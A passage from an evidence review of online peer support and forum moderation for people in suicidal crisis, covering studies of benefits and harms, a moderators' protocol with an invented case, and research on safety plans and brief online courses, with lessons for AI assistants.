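The strongest favourable evidence comes from *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 controlled studies with 5,825 participants. Compared with usual care, a waiting list or similar, peer support reduced depression by 0.28 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.47. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with peer support ended up less depressed than about 61% of the comparison group, and less anxious than about 68%. Programmes that peers ran alone did about as well as those that involved professionals.

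These results may not carry over to someone in crisis on an open forum. The participants were outpatients in a study, and many of the programmes used trained peers, whereas anyone can reply on Reddit. Croke and colleagues did not pool results on suicidality. Only five of the studies reported safety data. The adverse events in those five included suicide attempts and self-injury, but the researchers recorded no deaths related to the programmes.

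Lobban and colleagues examined forums that people were already using. Three-quarters of their respondents had anxiety or depression severe enough to count as a clinical case. Average anxiety fell by about 0.4 points every six weeks, from a starting score of 10.75 on a 21-point scale. This change is very small, and the study had no comparison group, so the forums may not have caused it. Only 326 of the 791 people completed the third survey. The team's conclusion that the impacts were "largely positive" therefore depends heavily on interviews and on 240 forum posts that the team selected because they contained the words "thank you for".

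*Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People*, a scoping review by Yuan, Davidson and colleagues (2026), is the most encouraging recent overview of how online peer support affects suicidal thoughts. Several of the studies it covers reported declines in suicidal ideation and self-harm, particularly where professionals took part and moderation was rigorous. But some of the programmes combined peer support with counselling or cognitive behavioural therapy, so peer support may not explain all of the improvement. Young people gave mixed accounts of using online peer support.

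### Which replies go with less suicidal posting?

In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) tried to find out which kinds of reply protect people. They studied 880 Reddit users who had posted in mental health forums between February and August 2014. Half of them posted in r/SuicideWatch during the next three months.

Commenters choose what to write and to whom, so a simple comparison would be misleading. De Choudhury and Kıcıman used propensity score matching to reduce this problem. For each of 11,278 words and phrases, a statistical model estimated how likely each user was to receive a comment containing it, given the user's earlier posts and the replies to them. The researchers then compared users who had received the word or phrase with users who had similar estimates but had not received it.

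Two raters sorted 200 comments containing the phrases with the largest effects. Among comments with phrases linked to less later posting in r/SuicideWatch, 31% offered esteem support (encouragement and confidence in the person) and another 23% offered network support (reminders that others in the group had been through the same thing). Among comments with phrases linked to more later posting, 40% simply acknowledged the person's feelings and 23% gave information or advice.

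The evidence is too weak to conclude that commenters should encourage people and stop telling them "I understand you are depressed". Only two of the 20 phrases listed as protective, "gently" and "sure of", pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a search through 11,278 phrases should turn up far more than two significant results by chance.

The statistical evidence is much stronger for the phrases that went with more posting, but these include "am sorry", "suicide" and "medication", which people tend to write to someone who already sounds unwell. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posters are in severe distress, and that commenters write "I am sorry" to half of them and to a tenth of the other 800. Half of the severe group and 5% of the others later post in a suicide forum, whatever commenters write. Of the 180 people who received the phrase, 54 (30%) post there, compared with 86 of the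 820 who did not (10%). The phrase seems to triple the risk although it has no effect. Matching corrects for this only to the extent that earlier posts reveal how distressed someone is.

The word "proud" had the strongest association with later posting in r/SuicideWatch. Yet in the Crisis Text Line study, affirmations such as "You should be proud of yourself" made texters slightly more likely to feel that the counsellor cared. Both findings could be true, because the studies measured different outcomes. Posting in r/SuicideWatch may mean that someone has become suicidal, or that someone who was already suicidal has found the courage to ask for help. Someone who never posts there may have recovered, or may have given up on forums. De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledge that their data do not meet the assumptions needed to establish cause and effect.

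### What happened when an app added moderators

The developers of a mental health app closed a service where users chatted without supervision and, eight months later, launched a very similar one with a moderator in every chat. This created a natural experiment, and *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) compared about 200,000 messages from the two services. The moderators were psychology students who had trained in peer support and earned $15 an hour.

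Users wrote about twice as many messages per conversation when a moderator was present, and the share of toxic messages fell from 5.2% to 1.0%. In the unmoderated chats, the researchers saw some signs of predatory behaviour, such as users pressing others to share pictures or social media accounts.

The team measured improvement by comparing users' wording in the first and last thirds of a conversation. The share of emotional words that were positive rose by 22 percentage points in moderated chats, compared with 9 among people who started unmoderated chats. Users in moderated chats also turned more towards the future, but their focus on themselves fell no more than that of people who started unmoderated chats.

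Three details make this gain less impressive. Moderated users began with more negative language and had only nearly caught up with the others by the end, so their larger gain does not mean that they left in a better state. They may have felt free to say worse things at the start, which would itself be a benefit. The study also included 7,079 unmoderated conversations but only 317 moderated ones. About 60% of the moderated conversations had no more than two participants, so many were probably one user talking to a psychology student. In those cases the study compared peers with a trained helper rather than unmoderated peers with moderated ones.

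The fall in toxic messages is harder to dismiss, because it was large and would be expected when somebody is watching. Wadden and colleagues did not measure suicidal thoughts during or after the chats.

### Evidence of harm

The Dutch forum in Spahn and colleagues' review, which was moderated and part of a suicide prevention website, had mixed results. Mokkenstorm, Mérelle and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration of Benefits and Potential Harmful Effects of an Online Forum*, surveyed 106 of its visitors, 78% of whom had severe suicidal ideation. Among those surveyed, 12% had come to find suicide methods and 3% to find someone to die with. Visitors valued the anonymity and peer support, but complained of few replies and a lack of personal contact.

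Mokkenstorm and colleagues asked the 49 people who had used the forum more than once how they felt right afterwards. Of these, 53% reported no change, 35% felt better and 12% felt worse. The researchers concluded that the forum had a "questionable benefit-to-risk ratio".

These percentages represent 26, 17 and 6 people. With so few respondents, the true share who felt worse could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The survey also had no comparison group, and this question left out people who tried the forum once and never returned, who may have liked it least. The survey is better evidence that a suicide forum attracts some people with dangerous intentions, even when a prevention service runs it.

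*Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* (Abou Seif, Bastien and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies, eight of them about online support. None had a control group. Many participants felt understood and less alone, often after professionals had treated them badly. In the two online studies that give figures, 41% to 50% of users said they harmed themselves less and credited the group. In one of these studies, 10% said they harmed themselves more. No participant in the ten studies described feeling less suicidal because of peer support, although the reviewers note that proper measures of suicidality would better show whether it has that effect.

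The most common risk in the review was triggering, where a story or image prompts someone to self-harm. In one study, 12 of 74 forum users said they visited the forum intending to be triggered, and some described feeling competitive about their injuries.

A second risk is escalation. Some users felt they had to post more extreme content to keep proving that they needed help. In a forum where the worst news attracts the most replies, members may lose attention as they recover, so even kind replies can make the problem worse.

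Forums can also draw people away from life offline. A member who feels understood online may see less need to tell a parent or a doctor. Some of the information users in these studies found useful was about hiding self-harm, which makes it harder for anyone nearby to notice. Replying is also a burden for members, who may have no training and be struggling themselves. The review excluded unmoderated forums, so these problems arose in communities with at least some moderation.

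Surveys suggest that bad experiences are common but not typical. *Understanding Safety in Online Mental Health Forums* (Marshall, Caton and colleagues, 2025) found that 22% of 504 users of three UK forums had felt distressed by posts they had read there. About 26% thought talking about their mental health on the forum might make them feel worse. The Australian survey covered social media in general, and its results were more evenly balanced. Among 145 people who had posted about self-harm or suicide, 25.5% said posting stopped them feeling suicidal, and 26.2% said it increased their suicidal thoughts.

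It is less clear whether reading about another member's suicidal thoughts does harm. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), staff at Supportiv, a US company that runs moderated group chats, reported that emotions improved during the chats even for people who had seen someone else disclose suicidal thoughts. But they included only chats that began with fairly strong negative emotion, which has more room to fall than to rise, and a language model scored the emotions from the text. They also left out users with active suicidal ideation, the people most relevant to the question.

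### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from who joins. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* (Lamont-Mills, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The 33 who went online for suicide-related reasons were more depressed, more socially anxious and at higher overall risk than the rest. If people who are already worse off choose forums, comparing them with non-users will make forums look harmful even if they do some good.

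According to the 2017 review *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm and suicidal behaviour in young people*, every study of support forums it covered had recruited participants through the forums themselves. Such studies can make forums look more helpful than they are, because they mostly reach people who found the forum worth returning to and miss those who left hurt or disappointed.

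Replies also vary greatly between communities. Only 130 of the Dutch forum's 330 members posted at least once in a year, and visitors unsurprisingly complained of few responses. r/SuicideWatch is more than a thousand times larger. Joglekar, Velupillai and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing Meso and Macro conversation structures in an online suicide support forum*, compared 50,754 of its threads with popular threads from elsewhere on Reddit. Replies came faster on r/SuicideWatch, and people were far more likely to answer each other. In the median thread, half of the exchanges went both ways, compared with 2.6% elsewhere. Some of that gap is due to size, because the r/SuicideWatch threads averaged about 8 posts and the others about 60, and people can't reply to everyone in a long thread. The study measured how conversations were structured, not whether they helped. Even on r/SuicideWatch, some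 posts get no comments.

A forum needs enough members to be active, but a larger one isn't always better. One host told Marshall and colleagues that forums for small regional health services had failed because too few people used them. But one study that Abou Seif and colleagues reviewed suggests that members of smaller groups are less likely to feel ignored.

Moderation differs just as much, from volunteers who delete posts after they appear to paid staff who read every message first. Checking everything first keeps out more harmful content, but it also delays replies to people who need them quickly. Banning someone in crisis may make the forum safer but put that person at greater risk. Marshall and colleagues warn that people whose posts about self-harm are removed may move to less restrictive forums. This is a realistic concern. Of the 26 people who told Lamont-Mills and colleagues what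 kinds of site they had used, 17 had visited pro-suicide sites, and 12 of those had also visited sites that oppose suicide.

Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Wadden and colleagues measured wording within a chat, Mokkenstorm and colleagues asked about feelings directly after a visit, and the trials measured symptoms over weeks or months. A community could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a thread might comfort someone for an evening but make them less likely to tell their doctor. Some of the findings that seem to conflict could therefore be different effects of the same forum.

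### What the observational studies cannot show

None of the observational studies above tracked which members attempted suicide or died, so they cannot show whether forums prevent suicide or cause it. They also cannot show that a particular kind of reply lowers a person's risk, because commenters adapt what they write to how the person seems. Even a pattern over time can have more than one explanation. *The Power of the Web*, an earlier review, describes a study in which people who wrote and received more posts in their first two months on a forum were less distressed in the third. The posts may have helped them, or people who were already recovering may have had more energy to take part.

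Forums could run better tests without shutting anyone out. A community with no system for following up unanswered posts could alert volunteers to a random half of them, then ask all the posters a few days later how they are feeling. Comparing the two groups would show how more reliable replies affect people. Such a trial could measure distress and suicidal thoughts, but like trials of crisis lines, it would need a very large number of participants to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

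## How do moderators respond to a post from someone in danger?

A moderator who finds a suicidal post has to help the person who wrote it and protect everyone else who might read it. Many mental health communities let people talk about suicidal feelings, but remove details of plans and methods and direct anyone in danger to a crisis service. The guidance behind these practices is sensible, but it rests mostly on the judgement of experts and people who have been suicidal, rather than on trials that tracked what happened to the people who posted. An AI assistant can follow much of it, except for the steps that only make sense when other people are reading.

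### The protocol, step by step

*Responding to suicidal content online*, a 2016 guide from the National Suicide Prevention Alliance, gives moderators a complete procedure. It is meant for anyone who runs an online community for adults in England and Wales, whatever the community is about. The alliance is a coalition of organisations that work to reduce suicide in England. The charity Mind produced the guide for it after consulting specialists and surveying people who had looked for support online while suicidal. IFTAS, a non-profit that helps moderators on independent social networks, was still recommending the guide in March 2026.

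The moderator first decides whether the post needs a reply from them. Every post about suicide should get a response, but other members can provide it. The moderator always steps in if the post is unsafe, if the person isn't getting appropriate support, or if they need urgent help. Moderators need to read the replies as well as count them, because some can be harmful. In *Factors Associated with Assistance and Baiting in Response to Threat of Suicide*, Phillips, Thakral and Mann examined 175 posts on the Reddit forum r/sad that expressed suicidal thoughts or intent. Other users offered help in 158 cases and nobody responded in 17, but in 11 cases someone suggested a method of suicide.

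Next, the moderator considers whether the post is safe for other readers. Talking about feelings is safe. The guide counts a post as unsafe if it describes a method, says when or how the person plans to die, says goodbye, glorifies suicide, or makes other members responsible for keeping the writer alive. The guide's text puts this step second, but its flow chart puts it first. The order could matter on a busy forum, because a moderator who removes the post first might get distracted and never reply to the person who wrote it.

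The third step is to judge how much help the person needs. Someone with suicidal thoughts who is not at immediate risk has a medium level of need, and should get empathy, a safe place to talk and information about further help. Someone who has a plan or clear intent, or is afraid they can't keep themselves safe, has a high level of need, and needs one-to-one crisis support from a trained professional. Someone who has already acted to end their life has an immediate need for emergency medical care.

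The alliance's guide has no low level, so even a vague remark about wanting to die starts at medium. *Moderating High-Risk Content*, from HealthUnlocked, a company that hosts health forums, has a low level for past or metaphorical references to self-harm. HealthUnlocked's moderators make such a post visible only to community members, watch the thread and move the post up a level if in doubt. This leaves more time for urgent posts, but moderators have to be able to tell a figure of speech from a hint. The alliance's guide warns that how people write doesn't always reflect how distressed they are. It advises moderators to look at the person's recent posts, check when the message was posted and, if possible, ask what is happening.

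The moderator then chooses between a public and a private reply. A public reply shows other members how to respond and reassures them that someone is dealing with the situation. But any back-and-forth conversation should be private, since it may turn to things that are unsafe for others to read. If the moderator can't contact the person privately, the guide recommends a single public reply.

Moderators also need to consider how much support they can offer. Anyone can send a one-off reply, but a conversation takes more time and confidence, and one-to-one therapeutic support requires professional training. Before starting a conversation, moderators should ask themselves whether they can follow through if the person needs help, whether they have someone to consult, and whether they could do the same again, because someone who gets an hour of their attention one night may well expect it the next.

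The guide advises moderators to listen, empathise, explain what the community can and can't do, and suggest where to get support. Their replies should not ask for reasons or offer solutions. This is more cautious than good practice on crisis lines, where making a plan together is associated with better outcomes, but a moderator who sends only one message can't make a plan with the person. The guide allows templates if moderators adapt them to the person, and warns that a badly used template can make someone feel rejected or ignored. The Crisis Text Line findings on stock phrases are consistent with this warning.

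After replying, moderators continue to monitor the person and the thread, and reassess if things seem to be getting worse. If they learn at any point that the person has a plan or has acted on it, they switch to the guide's emergency procedure. They first encourage the person to get help themselves, and only later consider calling the emergency services without the person's consent.

### Removing a post without punishing the writer

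Removing a post can hurt the person who wrote it, so the guide advises moderators who hide, delete or edit a post to write to the person and explain what they removed and why. The message should also tell the person where to get help and invite them to post again in safer words, without suggesting that they have done something wrong or upset anyone. The guide also advises moderators to accept that a very distressed person may be unable to follow the rules, and may be angry at first but grateful later.

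Editing a user's post can go badly even when moderators do it carefully. For *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, Perry, Lamont-Mills and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 professional moderators from three mental health forums in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Several said editing posts was among the hardest parts of the job. One called it "incredibly shaming" for the user. Another had just received an email from a man who said he was disheartened and would not come back. Others described users who responded with anger or withdrew from the forum.

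The interviews don't show how often this happens, because the researchers spoke only to moderators. Moderators remove content to protect readers, but Perry and colleagues point out that researchers still need to find out whether editing prevents harm or makes matters worse.

### The same message on a forum and to an AI assistant

An invented case shows how the protocol works. Rosa belongs to a forum for people caring for a parent with dementia. Late one Thursday night she writes: "Mum didn't know who I was again today. I've been thinking about ending my life for weeks, and I've decided it will be Sunday, when my sister has her. You've all been so kind. Goodbye, and please don't blame yourselves." By the time a volunteer moderator sees the post, two members have sent hugs.

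The hugs are kind, but Rosa has set a date, so the moderator needs to reply himself. The date and the goodbye also make the post unsafe for other exhausted carers, so he hides it. The date means her need is high, but the goodbye worries him more because the guide lists some goodbye messages as examples of immediate need. He checks her earlier posts, which describe weeks of broken sleep, and finds nothing to suggest that she has already acted, but he can't be sure without asking her.

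The moderator writes to Rosa privately and leaves a short public note so that the two members know someone is in touch with her. He is not a therapist, but he has an hour free and a colleague to consult, so he can offer a conversation. He tells her he has read her post and is worried about her, and asks whether she has done anything to harm herself. She says no, but she is alone and frightened. He says it must be painful to look after someone who no longer recognises her. He explains that he can't counsel her, and asks whether she could ring Samaritans now and see a doctor urgently in the morning. She agrees to ring.

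He waits until then to explain why he hid the post. He tells Rosa she did nothing wrong and is welcome to write again about her mother and how she is feeling, as long as she leaves out the date. Before he logs off, he leaves a note for the next moderator, who looks for Rosa on Friday morning and again before Sunday. If she writes that she can't wait until Sunday, the moderators go straight to the emergency steps.

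Now suppose that Rosa types exactly the same words into an AI assistant.

| Step | What the moderator does | What happens to the step with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the post need a reply? | Replies, because hugs are not enough | Vanishes: the assistant always replies, and nobody else will |
| Is it safe for other readers? | Hides the post | Vanishes: no other members can see it |
| How great is the need? | Judges it high, checks earlier posts and asks | Survives, though the assistant may know less about her past |
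| Public or private? | Writes privately and leaves a public note | Vanishes: the exchange is always private |
| How much support? | Offers a conversation, within his time and training | Changes: time is no longer the limit, but training and the power to act still are |
| Watch and reassess | A colleague looks for her on Friday and before Sunday | Changes: easy during the chat, difficult once she leaves |

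The biggest change is that the assistant should ask Rosa about the date, which she learns to leave out on the forum. In a private chat, it is one of the most useful things she has said. Forums have a removal rule to protect other readers. Software that blocked her message or ended the chat would be copying that rule where there are no other readers to protect.

If Rosa writes only to an assistant, she also misses hearing from forum members who have cared for a parent, and perhaps nobody knows she is in danger. On the forum, at least four people know by Friday. The assistant can encourage her to tell her sister, but it can't check on her before Sunday unless its makers have given it some way to follow up. It should tell her this, just as the moderator told her that he couldn't counsel her.

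### How other communities do it

Most of r/SuicideWatch's limits, such as those on tough love, guilt-tripping and recommending treatments, apply to the people who reply. The alliance's guide also advises against asking "What about your children/family/partner?" Someone who already feels like a burden may hear that question as further proof that they are letting people down. The rule about treatments exists because a stranger doesn't know what the person has already tried or what medicines they take, and r/SuicideWatch has no practical way to check whether the stranger is qualified.

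Mild-sounding encouragement of suicide is also against the rules on r/SuicideWatch. An undated notice from the subreddit explains that even wishing someone peace if they are fully committed to dying is likely to increase their pain. Moderators ask members to report such comments because they can't read everything. Someone copied the notice into *I am looking after myself*, a test thread on the website of SANE, an Australian mental health charity.

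A forum of that size with so few moderators has to rely on its members. Slate's *Reddit and suicide intervention* (2015) profiles a moderator who also worked for a suicide hotline and checked the forum two or three times a day. When she first saw it, she thought she had to get it shut down. She still thought Reddit was "a terrible place to try to do suicide intervention", but she stayed because some people felt comfortable nowhere else. People may turn to AI assistants for similar reasons, even if the setting is unsuitable.

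Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, asks much less of its volunteers. Under Stack Overflow's *Self-harm and suicide* policy, last updated in May 2023, users flag a worrying post and moderators pass it to the company. Paid staff then review every report by hand, without machine learning or other automation, which the policy rules out. The policy doesn't require anyone to engage with the person. This is reasonable for a site where people ask about software and volunteers never signed up for crisis work. But the process starts only when somebody notices the post, and the policy sets no time limit for the staff's review.

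Moderators on Side by Side, Mind's own forum, read every public post, but only after it appears. Mind's *Full community guidelines* closely resemble the alliance's guide, which Mind also produced. Members may discuss suicidal thoughts and feelings, but moderators hide methods, goodbyes and countdowns. Members can describe their own experience of medication, but can't suggest treatments or diagnoses to others, even if they are qualified. The forum offers no one-to-one crisis support.

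Two of the forum's rules are harder to defend. Under one, moderators hide "excessive" suicidal posting, which risks penalising people for staying suicidal. Under the other, they hide posts that discuss moderators' decisions. Mind's reason is that members sometimes misrepresent those decisions and cause mistrust. That may be true, but hiding the discussion makes it harder for members to notice if moderators are applying the rules unfairly.

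The Australian charity SANE, whose forums also have professional moderators, says careful language protects readers and also helps them feel able to offer support. A frightening post may get fewer replies because people don't know what to write.

TalkLife, a peer support app, bans discussion of suicide and directs people to crisis services. This protects other members and avoids implying that the app can handle emergencies. However, someone who is suicidal but not in immediate danger (the medium level in the alliance's guide) has to hide it or leave. The guide treats these people as the ones a community can help most directly.

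### How common these practices are

Charles, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2026), in *A Typology of Moderator Practices and Community Guidelines*, reviewed 80 documents about 52 online mental health communities. They sorted what moderators do into four groups:

- screening posts before or after they appear
- reacting to posts that members flag
- building the community, for example by welcoming newcomers and starting discussions
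- monitoring individual members, which includes watching for risk and directing people to outside help

The review, published in October 2026, confirms that moderators do much more than delete posts. It also suggests that communities are better at removing posts than at explaining why. Documents for 38 of the communities mention editing or removing content, but only 15 mention giving members feedback on decisions, and only six mention appeals. Documents for 22 communities describe contacting members or outside agencies about safety, and only seven of those name the police.

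These figures are rough. A community may explain its decisions without saying so in public, and the number of communities that screen posts is 41 in the paper's abstract but 52 in its main table. More importantly, Charles and colleagues left out communities whose main purpose is crisis support, which would rule out a forum like r/SuicideWatch. The review therefore describes how general mental health communities are run, and can't show what works best when someone is in danger.

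Some online communities have rules that are relevant to a crisis. One forbids general uplifting messages and allows encouragement only after the person replying has shown, to the poster's satisfaction, that they understand. Crisis-line research supports a similar order, with listening first. Another community states that its moderators do not give direct emotional support, even to members who feel suicidal. This limit is strict but clear, and it may be kinder than letting people expect help they won't get.

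### The strain on moderators

Perry and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators in late 2019 and early 2020, and many wanted to do more than refer people elsewhere. All had a degree or similar qualification in a field such as counselling, psychology, social work or communications, and ten were registered with a professional body. But their forums were for peer support, so their job was to spot risk and direct people to crisis services. A manager said new moderators had to learn to hold back many of their skills.

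One moderator described a user who had a suicide plan and had already spent hours on the phone to a crisis team that day. The user felt let down by the team, but the moderator could suggest nothing better than contacting it again, and she wondered what good she could do. An AI assistant would put a person in the same position as that user if it repeated the number of a service they had just tried.

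Perry and colleagues argue that forums should let qualified moderators use more of their skills. Many of the moderators interviewed want this, but the interviews can't establish whether it would help users. A forum would also have to decide how a counsellor licensed in one country can treat an anonymous person who may live in another. Its few moderators would have less time for other users, too. The three forums received between 69,365 and 240,000 posts a year, or roughly 190 to 660 a day, and moderators had to check for rule-breaking while responding to people in crisis.

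The work was harder because moderators often didn't learn whether someone had contacted a crisis service or even survived. Shifts ended in the middle of a crisis, emergency services didn't report back, and some users never returned. The alliance's guide recommends talking to someone after a shift, staying logged off outside work, and asking a colleague to reply if answering a post would make the moderator feel unsafe.

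Support from colleagues seems to help. In *Insights and Recommendations From Moderators and Community Members*, Jones, Lavelle and colleagues (2026) studied CommonGround, a new UK forum for people with long-term physical illnesses. Its five moderators, all clinicians, shared the work, left handover notes and discussed difficult posts in a group chat. They described the job as manageable. But the forum was quiet and did not offer crisis support, so their experience is weak evidence about moderating a busy forum where suicidal posts arrive every day.

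The CommonGround moderators had nearly the opposite problem to those in the earlier interviews. Some felt that their clinical experience made them too quick to see danger in ordinary distress, and they noticed that members often stopped talking once a moderator commented. The two groups of moderators dealt with different people, which probably explains much of the contrast. Moderators on a forum for low mood and chronic illness can often wait to see how other members respond, but waiting is much riskier when someone has announced a date for suicide.

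Jones and colleagues drew seven recommendations from interviews with 39 members and a focus group with the moderators. Communities should:

1. write their rules with people who have relevant experience
2. set out how to escalate a serious case
3. agree on a consistent tone
4. explain moderation decisions
5. give members tools such as a button for flagging posts
6. revise the rules as the community changes
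7. support their moderators

Most of this matches the alliance's guide, although the study did not test whether following the advice makes anyone safer. Of the 39 members interviewed, 11 had never logged in, so they could comment on the policies but not on how moderators applied them.

### What an AI assistant can copy

Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on similar kinds of judgement and sometimes on the same organisations. *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023), a guide for people aged 12 to 25, gathered such judgements more formally, through a Delphi study in which a panel of young people and a panel of suicide prevention experts had to agree on which advice to include. This kept one person's opinion from dominating and let the young people say what would feel patronising or cold. But both panels could still agree on advice that doesn't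 work. It is also uncertain whether moderation itself improves outcomes, so an assistant's makers should treat these protocols as a good first draft and test them.

Published rules are the easiest feature for AI assistants to borrow. The alliance's guide recommends that communities state what support they offer, whether it is confidential, and what they will do if they think someone is in danger. People need the same information about an assistant before they decide what to tell it, including whether a person might read the conversation or contact anyone. CommonGround's members mostly skimmed the policies when they signed up, so an assistant should also answer questions about its rules correctly during a conversation.

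A consistent voice matters because a sudden change can feel like rejection. If an assistant has been warm for an hour and then switches to formal warnings when the person mentions suicide, the person may conclude that they should have kept quiet. Consistency doesn't require identical wording, and the guide's advice on templates applies here too.

Graded responses would keep an assistant from treating every sad message as an emergency. Someone who sometimes wishes they were dead needs a conversation and some idea of where to find more help. Someone with a plan needs a trained person, and someone who has already acted needs emergency care. A moderator works out what the person needs, and an assistant skips that step if it gives all three the same phone numbers.

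The first judgement may be wrong or go out of date, so an assistant also has to reassess, which it can do more often than a moderator who looks in twice a day. If Rosa says she feels calmer and then mentions that she is writing letters to her family, the assistant should ask about the letters rather than rely on what she said ten minutes earlier. It should also notice when someone is recovering and let the conversation move on.

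Finally, people should not be cut off for telling the truth about suicidal thoughts. In its guide, the alliance warns that suspending an account may take away a valuable source of support, and asks moderators who have to do it to explain why and review the decision later. An assistant should refuse to give information about suicide methods, but it can keep talking with the person after refusing.

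## When does accurate information help a person in crisis?

Accurate information helps a person in crisis when it answers a question they have or gives them something they can do. It often has little effect, and it can do harm when it is used to argue with them or to reassure them over and over. Information is the least tested of the three kinds of help. Several randomised trials have tested whole courses, articles or plans, but none isolated the effect of telling someone a fact during a crisis.

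The evidence differs for four kinds of information:

- facts about what the person is going through, such as how a suicidal crisis tends to rise and fall
- practical steps for coping
- facts that bear on a frightening or false belief, such as the fear that a panic attack will kill you
- information that someone could use to harm themselves

The same fact can protect one reader and put another at risk, as with a warning about which medicines are dangerous together.

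### Education about suicidal thoughts

The review by Spahn and colleagues includes five studies of educational programmes, with mixed results.

| What people received | Who took part | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course with facts and videos of people who had been suicidal | 16 people, half of them with suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Interviews afterwards | Participants said it helped them make sense of their thoughts and seek help |
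| Website about depression and suicide, written for men | 421 people | Randomised; both groups had screening and details of support services | Suicidal thoughts fell in both groups, with no significant difference |
| Six-part online self-help course | 236 people | Randomised against a waiting list | Small but significant fall in suicidal thoughts |
| One article, by someone who had been suicidal or by an expert | 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt | Randomised against a comparison article | The first-person article slightly lowered suicide risk for at least a week |
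| Four programmes of information or support for relatives and friends | 131 people worried about a suicidal man | Compared without randomisation | Relatives reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts, with no difference between programmes |

Suicidal thoughts fell during the study of the men's website, and without a control group the website would have been given the credit. The study of relatives can't rule out that mistake, because everyone in it received some kind of programme and nobody asked the men themselves.

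The trial of single articles comes closest to testing information alone, since participants had nobody to talk to. Spahn and colleagues report a benefit only for the article by someone who had been suicidal, and the benefit was larger among people who had recently attempted suicide. Readers may find it easier to believe that a crisis can pass when the writer has come through one. But *Investigating the Impact of Lived Experience Stories* (2026), an experiment with people who had recently self-harmed, cites a review which found that the effect of self-harm content depends on the person and on when and where they come across it. The same story might therefore help someone at one time and upset them at another.

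### Safety plans

A safety plan is practical information that comes mostly from the person it is for. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, a review of interviews about safety planning, lists its six usual parts in order: warning signs, coping alone, distraction, turning to friends or relatives, contacting services, and keeping means of suicide out of reach.

Safety planning has good results for adults. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of six studies with 3,536 participants, in which people who received safety planning were 43% less likely to attempt suicide or die by it. If 14 in 100 people would otherwise do so, that would bring the number down to 8. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, which is plausible because a safety plan sets out what to do when the thoughts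 come and isn't designed to prevent them.

The psychiatrist Allan House thought the meta-analysis was too optimistic. In *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2022), he pointed out that some of the studies did not clearly define suicidal behaviour and that the studies varied too much to combine easily.

In an influential 2018 study, veterans treated in emergency departments who received a safety plan and follow-up calls had about half as much suicidal behaviour over six months as the comparison group. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department* describes the study as a randomised trial, but it was a cohort comparison, as *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* notes. Other differences between the two groups could therefore explain part of the result. A later randomised trial across eight emergency departments found that screening all adult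 patients and making safety plans with those at risk reduced suicides and suicide-related health visits by 43%.

The evidence for safety planning is much less encouraging for young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found ten studies with 1,002 participants and could pool five. Safety planning was not associated with fewer suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were small and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. Four of the ten did not describe what the plans contained.

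Follow-up may explain some of the difference between studies. According to *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026), a narrative review, safety plans seem to work better alongside follow-up calls and other care than alone. An AI assistant that helps someone write a plan but never mentions it again is offering the version with weaker evidence. Plans on a phone are popular with users, though *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* (2025) notes that only a few studies have tested whether they work, and none followed people for more than three months.

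### A short course on Tumblr

People have to find a course before it can help them. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, studied three courses that took five to eight minutes and reached people on Tumblr, which they already used. Koko, the non-profit where Morris worked, ran the courses.

When Tumblr users searched for any of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings, they saw links to crisis lines and other resources. A chatbot also messaged them and asked them to describe a recent bad situation and the thoughts that came with it. Software then sorted their answers and directed each user to peer support, a crisis line or a course. Those who said they were self-harming saw crisis lines and a link to a course called Project SAVE. The course explained how changing what you do can change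 how you feel, quoted other teenagers who had been through the same thing, and suggested alternatives to self-harm. At the end, it invited users to write advice for somebody else.

People completed the three courses 6,179 times in a year. Among teenagers who finished Project SAVE, average self-hate fell from 5.69 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale, and the desire to stop self-harming rose from 2.63 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. Among people who finished the other two courses, hopelessness fell by about half a point on a four-point scale.

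Ajmani and colleagues cite the Tumblr study as showing that Project SAVE was effective at reducing self-hate. That claim is too strong, because the study had no control group and measured only people who finished. Users started Project SAVE 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times. If the people who stopped early gained nothing, the average fall in self-hate among everyone who started would be about 0.35 points instead of 0.62. The original 30-minute version has better evidence. In a randomised trial with 565 participants, it did more than a comparison programme to reduce self-hatred and increase the desire to stop self-harming. Both of these effects were immediate, and the Tumblr study did not measure whether anyone later self-harmed less.

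In critical comments on the course, one user wrote that the advice "only works for the things one has control over" and would not help someone who was terminally ill or had just lost a loved one. Another harmed themselves because of overwhelming events, but the course assumed that self-hatred was the cause. A third missed "a sense of connection". The information was sound, but it didn't fit these people's problems. An AI assistant can avoid this mistake by asking what is wrong before it offers a technique.

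### Communities that depend on accurate facts

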